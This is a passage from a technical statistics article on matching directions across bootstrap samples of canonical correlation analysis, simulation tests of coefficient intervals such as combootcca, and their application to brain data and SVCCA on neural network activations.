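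Network researchers can easily collect a second large sample, which brain researchers can rarely do. They can run the same two networks on two non-overlapping sets of images or documents, compute the directions from each set, and compare them. This requires two fits and no assumptions about normality or the true correlations. However, it gives only one comparison and no intervals for the individual coefficients.

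## Matching directions across bootstrap samples: sign, order and rotation

Comparing two separate samples gives one measure of how far a direction moves, while a bootstrap gives thousands. But a bootstrap fits CCA separately to each resample, and CCA may return the same direction with the opposite sign, in a different place in the order, or mixed with neighbouring directions. One therefore has to match the directions from each resample (a replicate) to those from the full data (the reference) before computing intervals, and the choice of matching rule can affect whether an interval includes zero.

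### Why raw directions cannot be pooled

Suppose a neuron has a coefficient of 0.8 in the first direction, with a sampling error of about 0.05. If the program returns the opposite sign in half of 1,000 bootstrap samples, about 500 of the values lie near 0.8 and 500 near −0.8. Their average is about zero, and dropping the top and bottom 2.5 percent leaves an interval from −0.88 to 0.88. If the signs are matched first, the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90.

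Occasional reversals are nearly as harmful. If only 3 percent of the samples are reversed, the lower end of the interval still drops to about −0.75. Fisher, Caffo and colleagues (2014), in *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p > 1 million*, warn that arbitrary sign changes in PCA can likewise make the interval for any coefficient include zero, even if its absolute value hardly varies. The problem usually shows up as two peaks in a histogram of the replicates. Zabala and Pascual (2016), in *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives*, recommend this check for Q methodology, which groups people by how they rank a set of statements.

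Changes of order cause a different error. In the two-neuron example from the first section, the true directions are $(1,0)$ and $(-1.33,1.67)$. Suppose their correlations are so close that they trade places in 30 percent of the bootstrap samples. Matching signs alone flips the misplaced direction to $(1.33,-1.67)$, because that is closer in direction to $(1,0)$. The coefficient of $x_2$ in the first position is then near 0 in 70 percent of the samples and near −1.67 in the rest. Its average is −0.5, which hardly any sample produces, and its interval runs from about −1.74 to 0.09.

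### Matching signs

Kessler and Levina compare four treatments, starting with no matching at all as a baseline. The next is sign flipping. Write $\hat\beta_j,\hat\gamma_j$ for the reference directions and $\tilde\beta_k,\tilde\gamma_k$ for those of a replicate. The similarity between reference pair $j$ and replicate pair $k$ is the average of two cosines, one for each side:

$$G_{jk}=\tfrac12\left[\cos(\hat\beta_j,\tilde\beta_k)+\cos(\hat\gamma_j,\tilde\gamma_k)\right].$$

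If $G_{kk}$ is negative, sign flipping reverses both $\tilde\beta_k$ and $\tilde\gamma_k$. This preserves the relative signs between the two layers, which CCA does determine.

Applied researchers often correct only the signs. In *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behaviour relationships*, the preprint of the study of nine thousand children, Nakua, Yu and colleagues (2023) corrected sign flips in 1,000 bootstrap samples and treated a variable as stable if its 95 percent interval excluded zero. Under that rule, a variable can fail because its direction sometimes changes rank, even if its coefficient within that direction is steady.

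Before taking cosines, Kessler and Levina multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its variable, which gives the coefficients that CCA would have returned for standardised variables. Without this step, a neuron with a small output range would dominate the cosine, because it needs a large coefficient to have any effect. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the reference direction is $(0.92,\,39)$ and a replicate is $(0.99,\,-10)$. Their cosine is −0.99, so sign flipping would reverse the replicate. After rescaling, the directions are $(0.92,\,0.39)$ and $(0.99,\,-0.10)$, with a cosine of 0.88, and the replicate keeps its sign. The rescaled coefficients are used only for matching, and the intervals are computed from the original ones.

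Rescaling doesn't help when neurons are strongly correlated. In the earlier example, two neurons have a correlation of 0.99 and the true first direction is $(1,0)$. With about 1,200 inputs and canonical correlations of 0.90 and 0.88, a leak of 0.2 from the second direction is typical, and it can turn the first direction into $(-0.42,\,1.42)$. The new variate still correlates at 0.98 with the old one, but the cosine between the coefficient vectors is −0.29, so flipping the sign based on that cosine would reverse a direction that had the right sign. Averaging over the two sides prevents this if the other layer's neurons are less correlated, but not if both layers contain near-duplicates.

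Matching variates instead of coefficients avoids the problem. To do this, one would apply the replicate's directions to the original inputs and correlate the results with the reference variates. This is probably safer for networks because layers often contain strongly correlated neurons, though Kessler and Levina did not test it.

Correlating the coefficients themselves is riskier, because correlation first subtracts each vector's average coefficient. The vectors $(1.1,\,1.0,\,0.9)$ and $(0.9,\,1.0,\,1.1)$ are nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.99, but their correlation is −1. Fisher and colleagues prefer the dot product to the correlation for a similar reason, but find that the two rarely disagree in practice.

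### Matching order

The third treatment allows directions to change position as well as sign. Kessler and Levina first weight each similarity by the square roots of the two canonical correlations,

$$G^{w}_{jk}=\sqrt{\hat\rho_j}\;G_{jk}\,\sqrt{\tilde\rho_k},$$

and then choose the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ of replicate pairs to reference pairs that maximises

$$\sum_j \left|G^{w}_{j,\pi(j)}\right| .$$

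The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this maximum without trying every order. If a matched pair has a negative similarity, its sign is then reversed on both sides.

The weights make exchanges between strong and weak pairs less likely. For two pairs with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, keeping the order gives a total weight of $0.9+0.1=1.0$, while exchanging them gives $0.3+0.3=0.6$. The cosines for the exchange would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as large for it to be chosen. For correlations of 0.90 and 0.88, the two totals are almost equal, so the choice depends on the cosines.

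Zabala and Pascual use a simpler rule, which matches each reference factor to the replicate factor that correlates most strongly with it. As described, the rule allows one replicate factor to fill two positions. Suppose the first reference direction has similarities of 0.60 and 0.65 with the two replicate directions, and the second has 0.20 and 0.75. The rule would match both reference directions to the second replicate direction. If the weights are ignored, the assignment method would keep the original order, because its total similarity is 1.35, compared with 0.85 for the swapped order.

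### Matching by rotation

The fourth treatment is a Procrustes rotation. If the $K$ reference directions on one side form the columns of $\hat B$ and the replicate's form the columns of $\tilde B$, it finds the orthogonal matrix that brings the replicate closest to the reference:

$$T_B=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\left\|\hat B-\tilde B Q\right\|_F,\qquad \tilde B^\top\hat B=USV^\top\;\Rightarrow\;T_B=UV^\top .$$

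Kessler and Levina compute a separate matrix $T_\Gamma$ for the other side. Sign changes and reorderings are special cases of orthogonal transformations, so this treatment can make every correction the first three can, and many more.

Multiplying on the right by $Q$ does not turn each direction separately. It replaces each one with a weighted sum of all of them:

$$(\tilde BQ)_{\cdot j}=\sum_k Q_{kj}\,\tilde\beta_k .$$

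The new variates still have unit variance and remain uncorrelated within each layer, but across the layers their correlations become

$$T_B^\top\,\tilde R\,T_\Gamma,$$

where $\tilde R$ is the diagonal matrix of the replicate's canonical correlations. This product is generally not diagonal. For example, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 and a rotation of 30 degrees on both sides, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.17\\0.17&0.60\end{pmatrix}$$

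up to the signs of the off-diagonal entries. The first variate in one layer now correlates at only 0.80 with its partner, and it also correlates with the second variate in the other layer. The rotated directions are therefore not a CCA solution for any sample, and an interval computed from them does not describe how CCA's output varies. Because the two sides have separate rotations, Procrustes can even reverse one side and not the other.

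The correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.80 because the first pair already has the highest possible correlation, so mixing can only lower it. Danyluik, Zeighami and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data*, found that this effect can cause false positives in PLS permutation tests. Researchers often rotate the results from shuffled data towards the original results, which weakens the first component in the shuffled data and makes the original one look strong by comparison. In random data with no true association, the first component was usually significant at every sample size with rotation and rarely significant without it, although rotating only the smaller side produced fewer errors in small samples.

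Danyluik and colleagues consider rotation easier to justify for bootstrap samples than for shuffled data, because a bootstrap sample should contain the same effects as the original data, perhaps in a different order, whereas shuffling destroys them. This argument supports correcting the order of the directions, but it does not clearly support mixing them.

### Too little matching and too much

An example with two equal canonical correlations shows how much variation each way of matching directions removes. Suppose the layer has two uncorrelated neurons with unit variance, and the reference directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. We assume that every rotation of these two directions is equally likely in a bootstrap sample. The table gives the resulting 95 percent percentile intervals for the first direction, leaving out all other sampling error.

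| Treatment | Remaining angle from the reference | First neuron (reference value 1) | Second neuron (reference value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | −1.00 to 1.00 | −1.00 to 1.00 |
| Sign flipping | Up to 90° | 0.04 to 1.00 | −1.00 to 1.00 |
| Reordering and sign flipping | Up to 45° | 0.72 to 1.00 | −0.68 to 0.68 |
| Procrustes rotation | 0° | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

The intervals get narrower from the first row of the table to the last, although every row uses the same replicates. If the two correlations were well separated and only the signs varied, the intervals in the first row would be much too wide, because they would count arbitrary signs as uncertainty. Real effects would then go undetected. When the correlations are tied, the intervals in the last row are much too narrow, because the rotation removes the variation that makes the direction uncertain. Kessler and Levina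 describe choosing a treatment as balancing these two errors, and they recommend the weighted Hungarian method based on its results in simulations, which the next section covers.

The third row shows that even the recommended treatment can align replicates too closely with the reference. It treats a replicate turned by 80 degrees as a swap of the two directions plus a turn of 10 degrees, so no replicate can end up more than 45 degrees from the reference. The interval for the first neuron then excludes zero, even though the direction is arbitrary. Real replicates would cluster somewhat more around the reference because two sample correlations are never exactly equal, but that clustering would also be an accident of the sample. Interpreting an interval for directions with nearly equal correlations therefore also requires looking at the spectral gap.

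Reordering also changes what the interval describes. With sign flipping alone, it describes a neuron's coefficient in each sample's second most correlated direction, but after reordering it describes the coefficient in whichever direction most resembles the reference's second one. None of the treatments can correct the reference, so if the full sample has two directions in the wrong order, matching reproduces that error in every replicate.

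### Why rotation removes more in wide layers

In Zabala and Pascual's experiments, Procrustes alignment gave only slightly smaller estimates of variability than reordering and sign flipping, which they preferred for being more transparent. Kessler and Levina found that Procrustes intervals often missed the true value.

The number of directions may explain part of the disagreement, because a rotation with more free angles can fit more of the replicate's noise to the reference. A rotation of $K$ directions has $K(K-1)/2$ free angles. That gives three angles for the three factors kept in Zabala and Pascual's worked example, 45 for ten directions, and 130,816 for 512 directions.

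The problem is most severe on the side with fewer variables. If that side has $q$ variables and the analysis keeps all $q$ directions, the reference and the replicate can be written as $\hat\Gamma=\hat\Sigma_y^{-1/2}\hat V$ and $\tilde\Gamma=\tilde\Sigma_y^{-1/2}\tilde V$, where $\hat V$ and $\tilde V$ are square orthogonal matrices. The rotation $Q=\tilde V^\top\hat V$ then gives

$$\tilde\Gamma Q=\tilde\Sigma_y^{-1/2}\,\hat V .$$

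After alignment, the replicate's directions differ from the reference only through the estimate of the covariances within that layer. They no longer contain any of the replicate's information about the relationship between the two layers. One could shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, destroying any relationship, and still align the directions almost perfectly. In Kessler and Levina's simulations based on brain data, Procrustes intervals were especially poor for the smaller set of variables, as expected from this argument.

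### When a rotation is legitimate

Rotations among several directions do not affect a claim that concerns only the subspace they span, and some statisticians have recommended Procrustes matching for that reason. Fisher and colleagues object that intervals for single coefficients are unsuitable even for such claims. Procrustes matching removes variation that is a real part of how PCA's output changes between samples, and the variation that remains does not measure how much the subspace varies. At best, an interval computed after matching covers the coefficients of the true directions after they are rotated towards this particular sample, so its target changes with every new dataset.

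They recommend a confidence region for the subspace itself. For CCA, one can apply the first $K$ reference directions and the first $K$ replicate directions to the original inputs, and convert each set of variates to an orthonormal basis, $\hat U$ and $\tilde U$. The similarity between the two subspaces is

$$s=\left\|\hat U^\top\tilde U\right\|_F^2=\sum_{i=1}^K\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. Rotating either basis leaves $s$ unchanged, so no matching is necessary. The 5th percentile of $s$ across the replicates sets the boundary, and the 95 percent region contains every $K$-dimensional subspace at least that similar to the reference. For 25 directions, the highest possible value is 25. A 5th percentile of 24 would mean an average squared cosine of 0.96, or about 11.5 degrees if all the angles were equal. This measure would suit the projection experiments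 in *SVCCA*, whose results depend only on the subspace.

Rotation can also be useful when the target comes from outside the sample. Fisher and colleagues describe rotating both the reference and the replicates towards a matrix chosen before collecting the data, based on theory or earlier research. For networks, the target could be the directions from a separate set of images. The rotated coefficients then have a fixed meaning, but they describe the axes within the subspace that best match the target, not the axes CCA selected.

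Researchers can also fix signs with labels, for example by orienting each variate so that sycophantic responses have the higher average. But labels don't determine the order of the directions or prevent them from mixing.

### From replicates to intervals

There are two common ways to compute an interval from the matched replicates. The normal interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the replicates. The percentile interval is the one described in the first section. Kessler and Levina found the normal interval in several applied papers and in the software package RGCCA, while the percentile interval seems to be rarely used with CCA.

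The normal interval assumes that the estimate is unbiased and its errors are normally distributed. Both assumptions can fail for large coefficients. Take a direction of $(1,0)$ over two uncorrelated neurons of unit variance, and suppose the replicates tilt away from it by normally distributed angles with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The first coefficient is the cosine of the tilt, so a tilt either way lowers it from its maximum of 1. Across the replicates, this coefficient averages 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

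| Type of interval | Interval for the first coefficient |
|---|---|
| Normal, centred on the estimate | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| Normal, centred on the replicates' average | 0.78 to 1.10 |
| Percentile | 0.71 to 1.00 |

Both normal intervals include impossible values and leave out some of the lowest replicate values. (Fisher and colleagues use the second version for PCA.) The percentile interval follows the skew of the distribution.

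However, the percentile method does not correct bias. Sampling error shrinks a direction's largest coefficients, as in the earlier example with 101 variables. The estimate already has this shrinkage, and resampling adds more, so the whole interval can lie too close to zero. Kessler and Levina suggest two possible remedies that need more study. A double bootstrap resamples each bootstrap sample to estimate the bias, and a bias-corrected and accelerated interval shifts the percentiles to allow for bias and skew.

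Percentile intervals also need more replicates than standard deviations do, because they depend on the tails. Fisher and colleagues cite 1,000 to 2,000 replicates for percentiles and 50 to 200 for standard deviations. Zabala and Pascual mention a rule of thumb for PCA of at least 40 replicates per observation. This is manageable for a few dozen survey respondents, but 10,000 network inputs would require at least 400,000 fits.

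### The combootcca algorithm

Kessler and Levina combine weighted Hungarian matching with percentile intervals in a method called combootcca ("computational bootstrap for CCA"), which they provide as an R package.

1. Fit CCA to the full data and scale the directions so that the variates have unit variance. These directions are the reference.
2. Draw $N$ rows with replacement, using the same rows from both activation matrices.
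3. Fit CCA to the resampled data, with the same scaling.
4. For matching only, multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its variable in the corresponding sample.
5. Compute the cosine between every reference direction and every replicate direction on each side, and average the two sides.
6. Multiply each average by the square roots of the two canonical correlations.
7. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment with the largest total absolute similarity.
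8. Reorder the replicate's original, unscaled directions accordingly. Where the matched similarity is negative, reverse the sign on both sides.
9. Store the result and repeat from step 2. Kessler and Levina use 10,000 repetitions.
10. For each coefficient, report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored values.

The published pseudocode omits step 4, which appears only in the text, so an implementation based on the pseudocode alone would match unscaled coefficients. Storing every direction from 10,000 repetitions would take about 42 gigabytes for two 512-neuron layers. Matching requires all the directions, but after each repetition one can keep only those of interest. SVCCA requires further changes because its retained singular vectors also vary between samples.

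### Avoiding the matching problem

Some methods need no matching. The R function *Bootstrap for Canonical Correlation Analysis (CCA)* (Guillemot and Abdi, 2019) runs CCA only once, on the full data, and keeps the resulting variates fixed, so their signs and order cannot change. In each bootstrap sample, it multiplies the resampled variables on one side by the matching values of the other side's variates. It then divides the mean of each product across bootstrap samples by its standard deviation and marks the result as significant if the ratio exceeds 2 in absolute value, a rule based on the normal approximation.

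The products measure how strongly a variable is associated with a fixed variate on the other side, so they are closer to loadings than to coefficients. Because the method treats that variate as known, the ratio does not include uncertainty about how the variate would differ in another sample. In this respect the method resembles very strict matching. It can support a statement about one particular variate, but not a claim that the same direction would reappear with new inputs.

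The test of Tran and Li avoids resampling altogether. It divides the squared coefficient by its estimated variance,

$$W_j=\frac{N\,\hat\beta_{j1}^2}{\hat\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\hat\beta_{j1}$ is variable $j$'s coefficient in the leading direction and $\hat\sigma_j^2/N$ estimates its variance. Squaring makes the sign irrelevant. The test covers only the leading direction and assumes a clear gap after it, so order is not an issue either. With 3,000 observations and 26 variables on each side, it took less than a millisecond on a laptop, while combootcca took 1.7 seconds for 2,000 resamples.

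To compare the two methods, Tran and Li converted the matched replicates into a *p*-value by doubling either the share of values at or below zero or the share above zero, whichever was smaller. If 12 of 2,000 values are at or below zero, the *p*-value is 0.012. On data from 3,056 children and young adults, with 21 measures of brain connectivity and 4 behavioural scores, the same 5 of the 25 coefficients were significant at the 5 percent level under both methods. The quick test is thus a useful check on the bootstrap for the leading direction, but it gives no interval for the coefficient and no information about the later directions.

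## How often the intervals are right: tests against known directions

The true coefficients are unknown for measured data, so it is impossible to check whether an interval contains them. Kessler and Levina therefore simulated data from directions they chose and counted how often the intervals from combootcca and three other methods contained the true values. The results differ sharply between true coefficients that are zero and those that are not.

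### Two simple simulations

The first simulation has 1,000 observations from a normal distribution and one non-zero canonical correlation, set to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2. One side has 10 or 100 variables and the other has 10. In the "dense" version, half of the variables on each side have equal non-zero coefficients, and in the "sparse" version only the first two do. The second simulation fixes the first correlation at 0.9 and adds a second one of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. (The printed formula gives the second sparse direction non-zero coefficients on all but two variables, which would break CCA's orthogonality condition, so this is presumably a misprint.)

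For each setting, Kessler and Levina drew 1,000 datasets and tracked one zero and one non-zero coefficient per direction. They accepted either sign of the true direction but made no allowance for directions in the wrong order. They compared combootcca with three alternatives.

- Anderson's formula gives a large-sample variance for each coefficient, and the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
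- Split-sample regression runs CCA on half of the data and keeps one side's direction. In the other half, it uses that direction to compute a variate and regresses the variate on the other side's variables, which gives ordinary regression intervals.
- Debiased sparse CCA corrects an estimate of the first direction for bias and uses the corrected estimate's limiting distribution. It offers nothing for later directions.

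The comparison is somewhat unfair to the last method because Kessler and Levina switched off its sparsity penalty. They acknowledge that the method's theory may not apply without the penalty.

### Zero coefficients

When the true value is zero, an interval that excludes zero is a false positive. For networks, this would mean naming a neuron as part of a shared feature when it contributes nothing. The table shows where each method's 95 percent intervals contained a true zero about 95 percent of the time.

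| Method | First direction, 10 against 10 variables | First direction, 100 against 10 | First direction, second correlation of 0.8 | Second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's formula | Yes | Only on the 10-variable side | Only with equal sizes, or on the smaller side | Only with equal sizes |
| Split-sample regression | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Debiased sparse CCA | Not at a correlation of 0.2 | Only at a correlation of 0.9 | No | No intervals |
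| combootcca | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anderson's formula probably fails on the larger side because it leaves out the directions that have no counterpart on the smaller side. With 100 variables on one side and 10 on the other, its sum would include only 9 of the larger side's 99 other directions. If the variables are uncorrelated, the interval for a zero coefficient would then be about 30 percent of the right length. The formula omits no directions on the 10-variable side, which fits the good coverage there.

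With equal sizes, the formula works even though it assumes distinct positive correlations and nine of the ten in the first simulation are zero. This tie doesn't matter for the first direction, because the nine tied directions have the same multiplier, so rotating them among themselves leaves the sum unchanged.

Split-sample regression fails when the gap is small because it treats an estimated direction as known. Kessler and Levina suggest that its intervals are valid, but for the wrong quantity. A rough calculation supports this for variables that are uncorrelated within each set, directions with two non-zero coefficients each, and canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.8. With 500 observations in each half, the error in the fixed direction typically shifts the regression's target for a zero coefficient by about 0.05. The regression's standard error is about 0.02, so a nominal 95 percent interval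 would contain zero about 60 percent of the time.

The intervals from combootcca and Anderson's formula widen as the second correlation approaches the first, as they should. Combootcca was the only one of the four methods to control false positives in every setting of these two simulations.

### Why large coefficients shrink

Coverage is worse for non-zero coefficients. With 10 variables on each side, every method except Anderson's formula has coverage below the nominal level when the correlation is small. With 100 variables on one side, combootcca's coverage falls further below that level, especially for coefficients on that side and in the sparse version.

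Kessler and Levina trace this to the unit-variance constraint, which roughly fixes the length of the coefficient vector. Sampling error adds small spurious coefficients to many variables, and since the total length cannot grow, the true coefficients have to shrink. In symbols, if $\theta$ is the angle between the true and estimated directions in whitened coordinates, then approximately

$$\hat\beta_1\approx\cos\theta\;\beta_1+\sin\theta\;\delta,$$

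where $\delta$ is a random direction whose variate has unit variance and does not correlate with the true one. The errors in $\delta$ average out over repeated samples, but the factor $\cos\theta$ does not. A true zero stays at zero on average, because there is nothing to shrink.

Pu and colleagues' formula for this angle gives the size of the effect. The table shows the fraction of a true coefficient that remains in an average estimate, calculated with this formula for each side of the first simulation.

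| Side | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, against 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 10 variables, against 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 variables, against 10 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

The last two values in the right-hand column are only rough, because a correlation of 0.2 is barely above the detection threshold of 0.18 for these sizes. As in the simulations, shrinkage is negligible at a correlation of 0.9 and worst for the larger side at 0.2.

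Shrinkage also explains why the intervals miss more often when the true direction is sparse. In an example with 100 uncorrelated variables and a canonical correlation of 0.5, a sparse direction has two nonzero coefficients of 0.71, which shrink to about 0.61 with a sampling error of about 0.04. The shortfall is more than two and a half standard errors, so most intervals for these coefficients will miss the true value. A dense direction has fifty nonzero coefficients of 0.14, which shrink to 0.12 with a sampling error of 0.05. That shortfall is less than half a standard error and hardly affects coverage.

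Kessler and Levina checked the explanation by looking at which side of the true coefficient the intervals fall on when they miss it. When the correlation is small, especially in the sparse version, the intervals that miss a non-zero coefficient generally lie too close to zero. Such an interval can still correctly exclude zero, as in the earlier example with 101 variables. Of the three methods that controlled false positives in the first simulation, combootcca was generally the best at detecting non-zero coefficients.

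Results for the second direction are similar. In the dense version, combootcca reaches 95 percent coverage of non-zero coefficients when the two sets have the same number of variables. With 100 variables in one set and 10 in the other, coverage is close to 95 percent except when the second correlation is 0.2. In the sparse version with sets of unequal size, coverage is again poor, though the intervals still detect some of the non-zero coefficients.

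More data reduces the problem slowly. When there are many observations per variable, a coefficient $b$ on a side with $p$ variables shrinks by about

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{p-1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2},$$

while its standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. The ratio of shrinkage to standard error is therefore proportional to $p/\sqrt N$, and halving it takes four times as many observations. Having many more observations than variables is not enough if $p$ is large compared with $\sqrt N$, which is only 32 for 1,000 observations.

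Tran and Li's theory has the same asymmetry. Their test works at a true zero as long as the number of variables grows more slowly than $N$. But they note that for estimates of this kind in general, the normal approximation can fail unless the number of variables grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$.

One could in principle undo the shrinkage by dividing each coefficient by an estimate of $\cos\theta$. The formula of Pu and colleagues gives this estimate when the signal is well separated. Kessler and Levina did not test this correction, which would depend on the formula's assumptions.

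### A simulation modelled on brain scans

The third simulation is closer to a real analysis. Kessler and Levina took the covariance matrix of a brain-imaging dataset with 250 brain variables, 11 behavioural scores and 2,969 children, and treated it as the true covariance. They then changed one coefficient in one of the first two directions on either side, setting it to zero, to the average absolute size of the other coefficients in that direction, or to the size of the largest. They rebuilt the covariance matrix to match and drew normally distributed data from it.

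For the first direction, only combootcca reached 95 percent coverage in every case. Anderson's formula reached it on the behavioural side, which has fewer variables. Debiased sparse CCA came close on the brain side but did poorly on the behavioural side. For the second direction, combootcca was at or near 95 percent for the zero and average-sized coefficients but fell short for the largest ones, again because its intervals lay too close to zero. Other methods sometimes detected more non-zero coefficients, but when they did, they also produced more false positives.

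This simulation probably gives better results than real data of the same size would, because its true correlations are the sample correlations from the original dataset, which overfitting had already inflated. For two unrelated datasets with these dimensions, Wachter's formula gives a largest sample correlation of about 0.35. A real study with lower true correlations would have larger tilts and more shrinkage.

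### Which matching rule and which interval

Kessler and Levina also used the first and third simulations to choose one of the four ways of matching directions and one of the two kinds of interval.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal interval, any matching | Coverage generally too low when the correlation is small |
| Percentile interval, Procrustes rotation | Coverage too low in many settings |
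| Percentile interval, no matching or sign flipping | Better coverage, but lower power than weighted reordering |
| Percentile interval, weighted reordering | Best power of the remaining options |

The failure of the normal interval matters most in practice, since applied papers often use it.

Weighted reordering helps even in the first simulation, which has only one real signal. When that signal's correlation is small, a pair that reflects only noise can rank first in a bootstrap sample, and sign flipping cannot correct that. The comparison is somewhat circular because Kessler and Levina chose the final version of combootcca using two of the designs on which they report its performance. However, that version performed best in both designs, which differ considerably in size and structure.

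### Brain connectivity and eleven cognitive tests

The third simulation is based on data from the ABCD study. Kessler and Levina analysed resting-state brain scans and scores on 11 cognitive tests from 5,937 children. Each scan gives 87,153 values, one for the strength of the connection between each pair of 418 brain regions.

They split the children at random into two halves. In the first half, they estimated how age, sex, head movement and race or ethnicity affect the measurements, and computed the 250 leading principal components of the corrected brain data. They applied the same correction and components to the second half and ran CCA only there. Because the components are fixed in advance, the bootstrap does not have to account for how they were estimated.

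Three canonical correlations were significant at the 5 percent level, but only the first was well separated from the rest. The intervals for the test scores were much shorter in the first direction than in the next two, as the theory of small gaps predicts. In the first direction, the intervals for vocabulary, reading, working memory and matrix reasoning all excluded zero and had the same sign. Psychologists usually treat vocabulary and reading as measures of acquired knowledge, and working memory and matrix reasoning as measures of reasoning ability. Kessler and Levina suggest that the first pair of canonical directions may reflect general cognitive ability.

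On the brain side, several of the 250 coefficients in the first direction were significantly different from zero, compared with one in the second direction and none in the third. Kessler and Levina did not correct for the number of intervals. If all 250 coefficients were negligible and the intervals had exactly 95 percent coverage, about 12 intervals would exclude zero by chance, so the single significant coefficient in the second direction is not evidence of a real effect. Finding so few in the second and third directions also suggests that the intervals are too wide when the correlations are close together, which is safer than being too narrow.

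The brain coefficients are for principal components, so Kessler and Levina converted them back into connection strengths to draw maps. In one version, they first set every non-significant coefficient to zero. Those maps show which connections the significant components involve, but the intervals apply to the components, not to individual connections.

### Tests by other researchers

Kessler and Levina released their paper as a preprint in 2023. It has apparently not appeared in a journal, since Tran and Li still cite the preprint in October 2026. Tran and Li compared their own test with combootcca, which they ran with 2,000 bootstrap samples instead of 10,000. They measured how often each method identified a coefficient of the first direction as non-zero.

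In Tran and Li's first experiment, each side had 18 to 36 variables, with 2,000 to 4,000 observations and correlations of 0.85 and 0.75. When a coefficient was truly zero, combootcca rejected zero in 4.6 to 5.4 percent of runs, close to the intended 5 percent. Its power was within one percentage point of that of Tran and Li's test. Both methods detected the non-zero coefficient in only about 30 percent of runs, because Tran and Li had made it a fifth of the size of the others before scaling.

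Their second experiment, described earlier, uses five data distributions, four of them non-normal, with covariances taken from real brain-connectivity and behavioural data. The table shows the range across the five distributions for each of the two methods, as a percentage of runs.

| | True zero rejected | Non-zero brain coefficient detected | Non-zero behavioural coefficient detected |
|---|---|---|---|
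| combootcca | 2.0–4.2 | 10.4–14.4 | 77.6–83.0 |
| Tran and Li's test | 3.8–6.8 | 14.2–18.6 | 88.0–92.2 |

Combootcca therefore still controlled false positives with moderately non-normal data, and did so more strictly than intended. This made it less powerful than Tran and Li's test, by up to about 10 percentage points for the behavioural variables. Tran and Li's test looks like the better choice for deciding only whether a variable contributes to the first direction, when the first correlation is well separated.

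Tran and Li counted only rejections, so their experiments do not measure how often intervals contain a non-zero coefficient. They leave for future work the problem of building intervals for coefficients when the number of variables grows with the sample size. The sparse method of Wu and colleagues and the alignment formula of Pu and colleagues do not provide such intervals either. None of this work contradicts the finding that combootcca's intervals are dependable when the true coefficient is zero and often too close to zero when it is not.

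### Conditions the simulations leave out

All three of Kessler and Levina's simulations use independent, normally distributed observations rather than network activations. Tran and Li use non-normal data, but these are probably still closer to normal than activations are.

The dimensions are also modest. The largest case has 250 variables on one side and 11 on the other, whereas two network layers may each have hundreds or thousands of neurons. The two simple simulations also have fairly large gaps between correlations. The closest pair, 0.9 and 0.8, is much easier to separate than the earlier example of 0.90 and 0.88.

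There is reason to doubt that the results extend to wide layers. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (2016) found, in theory and in simulations, that the bootstrap is generally inaccurate for the eigenvalues of large covariance matrices, which PCA relies on, when the number of variables is large relative to the sample. The one useful exception was a small number of large eigenvalues, each distinct and well separated from the rest, because the problem is then effectively low-dimensional.

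That result concerns PCA, but CCA also depends on the decomposition of an estimated matrix, so the same exception may well apply. The first direction in the brain data fits the exception because its correlation is well above the others, but directions from two similar networks with dozens of correlations between 0.95 and 1 would not.

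## Applying the bootstrap to SVCCA and network activations

Kessler and Levina tested combootcca on independent observations of variables fixed in advance. But SVCCA builds its variables from the same inputs it then analyses, and activation matrices often have hundreds of columns and many related rows. Small changes to the procedure address some of these differences, while others require more inputs or further experiments.

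### Repeating the decomposition in every bootstrap sample

An SVCCA direction $Qa$ combines the retained singular vectors $Q$ with the CCA coefficients $a$, and both depend on the sample. Computing $Q$ once and repeating only the CCA step leaves the variation in $Q$ out of the bootstrap intervals, which will usually make them too narrow. The whole analysis, including the SVD, therefore needs to be repeated on each bootstrap sample.

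1. Draw $N$ rows with replacement, using the same rows from both activation matrices.
2. Centre the resampled matrices, compute a new SVD of each, and apply the same cut-off rule as in the original analysis.
3. Run CCA on the retained components.
4. Multiply the resulting coefficients by the new singular vectors to get one coefficient per neuron.
5. Match these directions to the reference and store them, as in combootcca.

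The cut-off can matter a great deal. Suppose a layer has two neurons with unit variance whose correlation in the sample is 0.98. Their sum carries 99 percent of the variance and their difference carries 1 percent, so the sum alone exactly meets a 99 percent cut-off. Suppose also that there are 1,000 inputs and that ordinary CCA gives canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, with $(1,0)$ as the first direction. In about half of the bootstrap samples, the sum alone reaches the cut-off, and SVCCA can only return equal coefficients of about 0.50. In the other half, SVCCA keeps both components and returns roughly $(1,0)$. The table gives approximate 95 percent percentile intervals for the second neuron's coefficient.

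| Treatment of the cut-off | Interval for the second neuron |
|---|---|
| Reapply the 99 percent rule in each sample | −0.17 to 0.52 |
| Always keep one component | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Always keep both components | −0.20 to 0.20 |

Each interval is reasonable for the procedure in its row, but the procedures estimate different quantities. When SVCCA keeps one component, the interval for the second neuron's coefficient is narrow and excludes zero, even though that neuron contributes nothing in ordinary CCA. Truncation removes the only component that distinguishes the two neurons, so they get equal weight. Stable SVCCA coefficients can therefore reflect the truncation more than the relationship between the layers.

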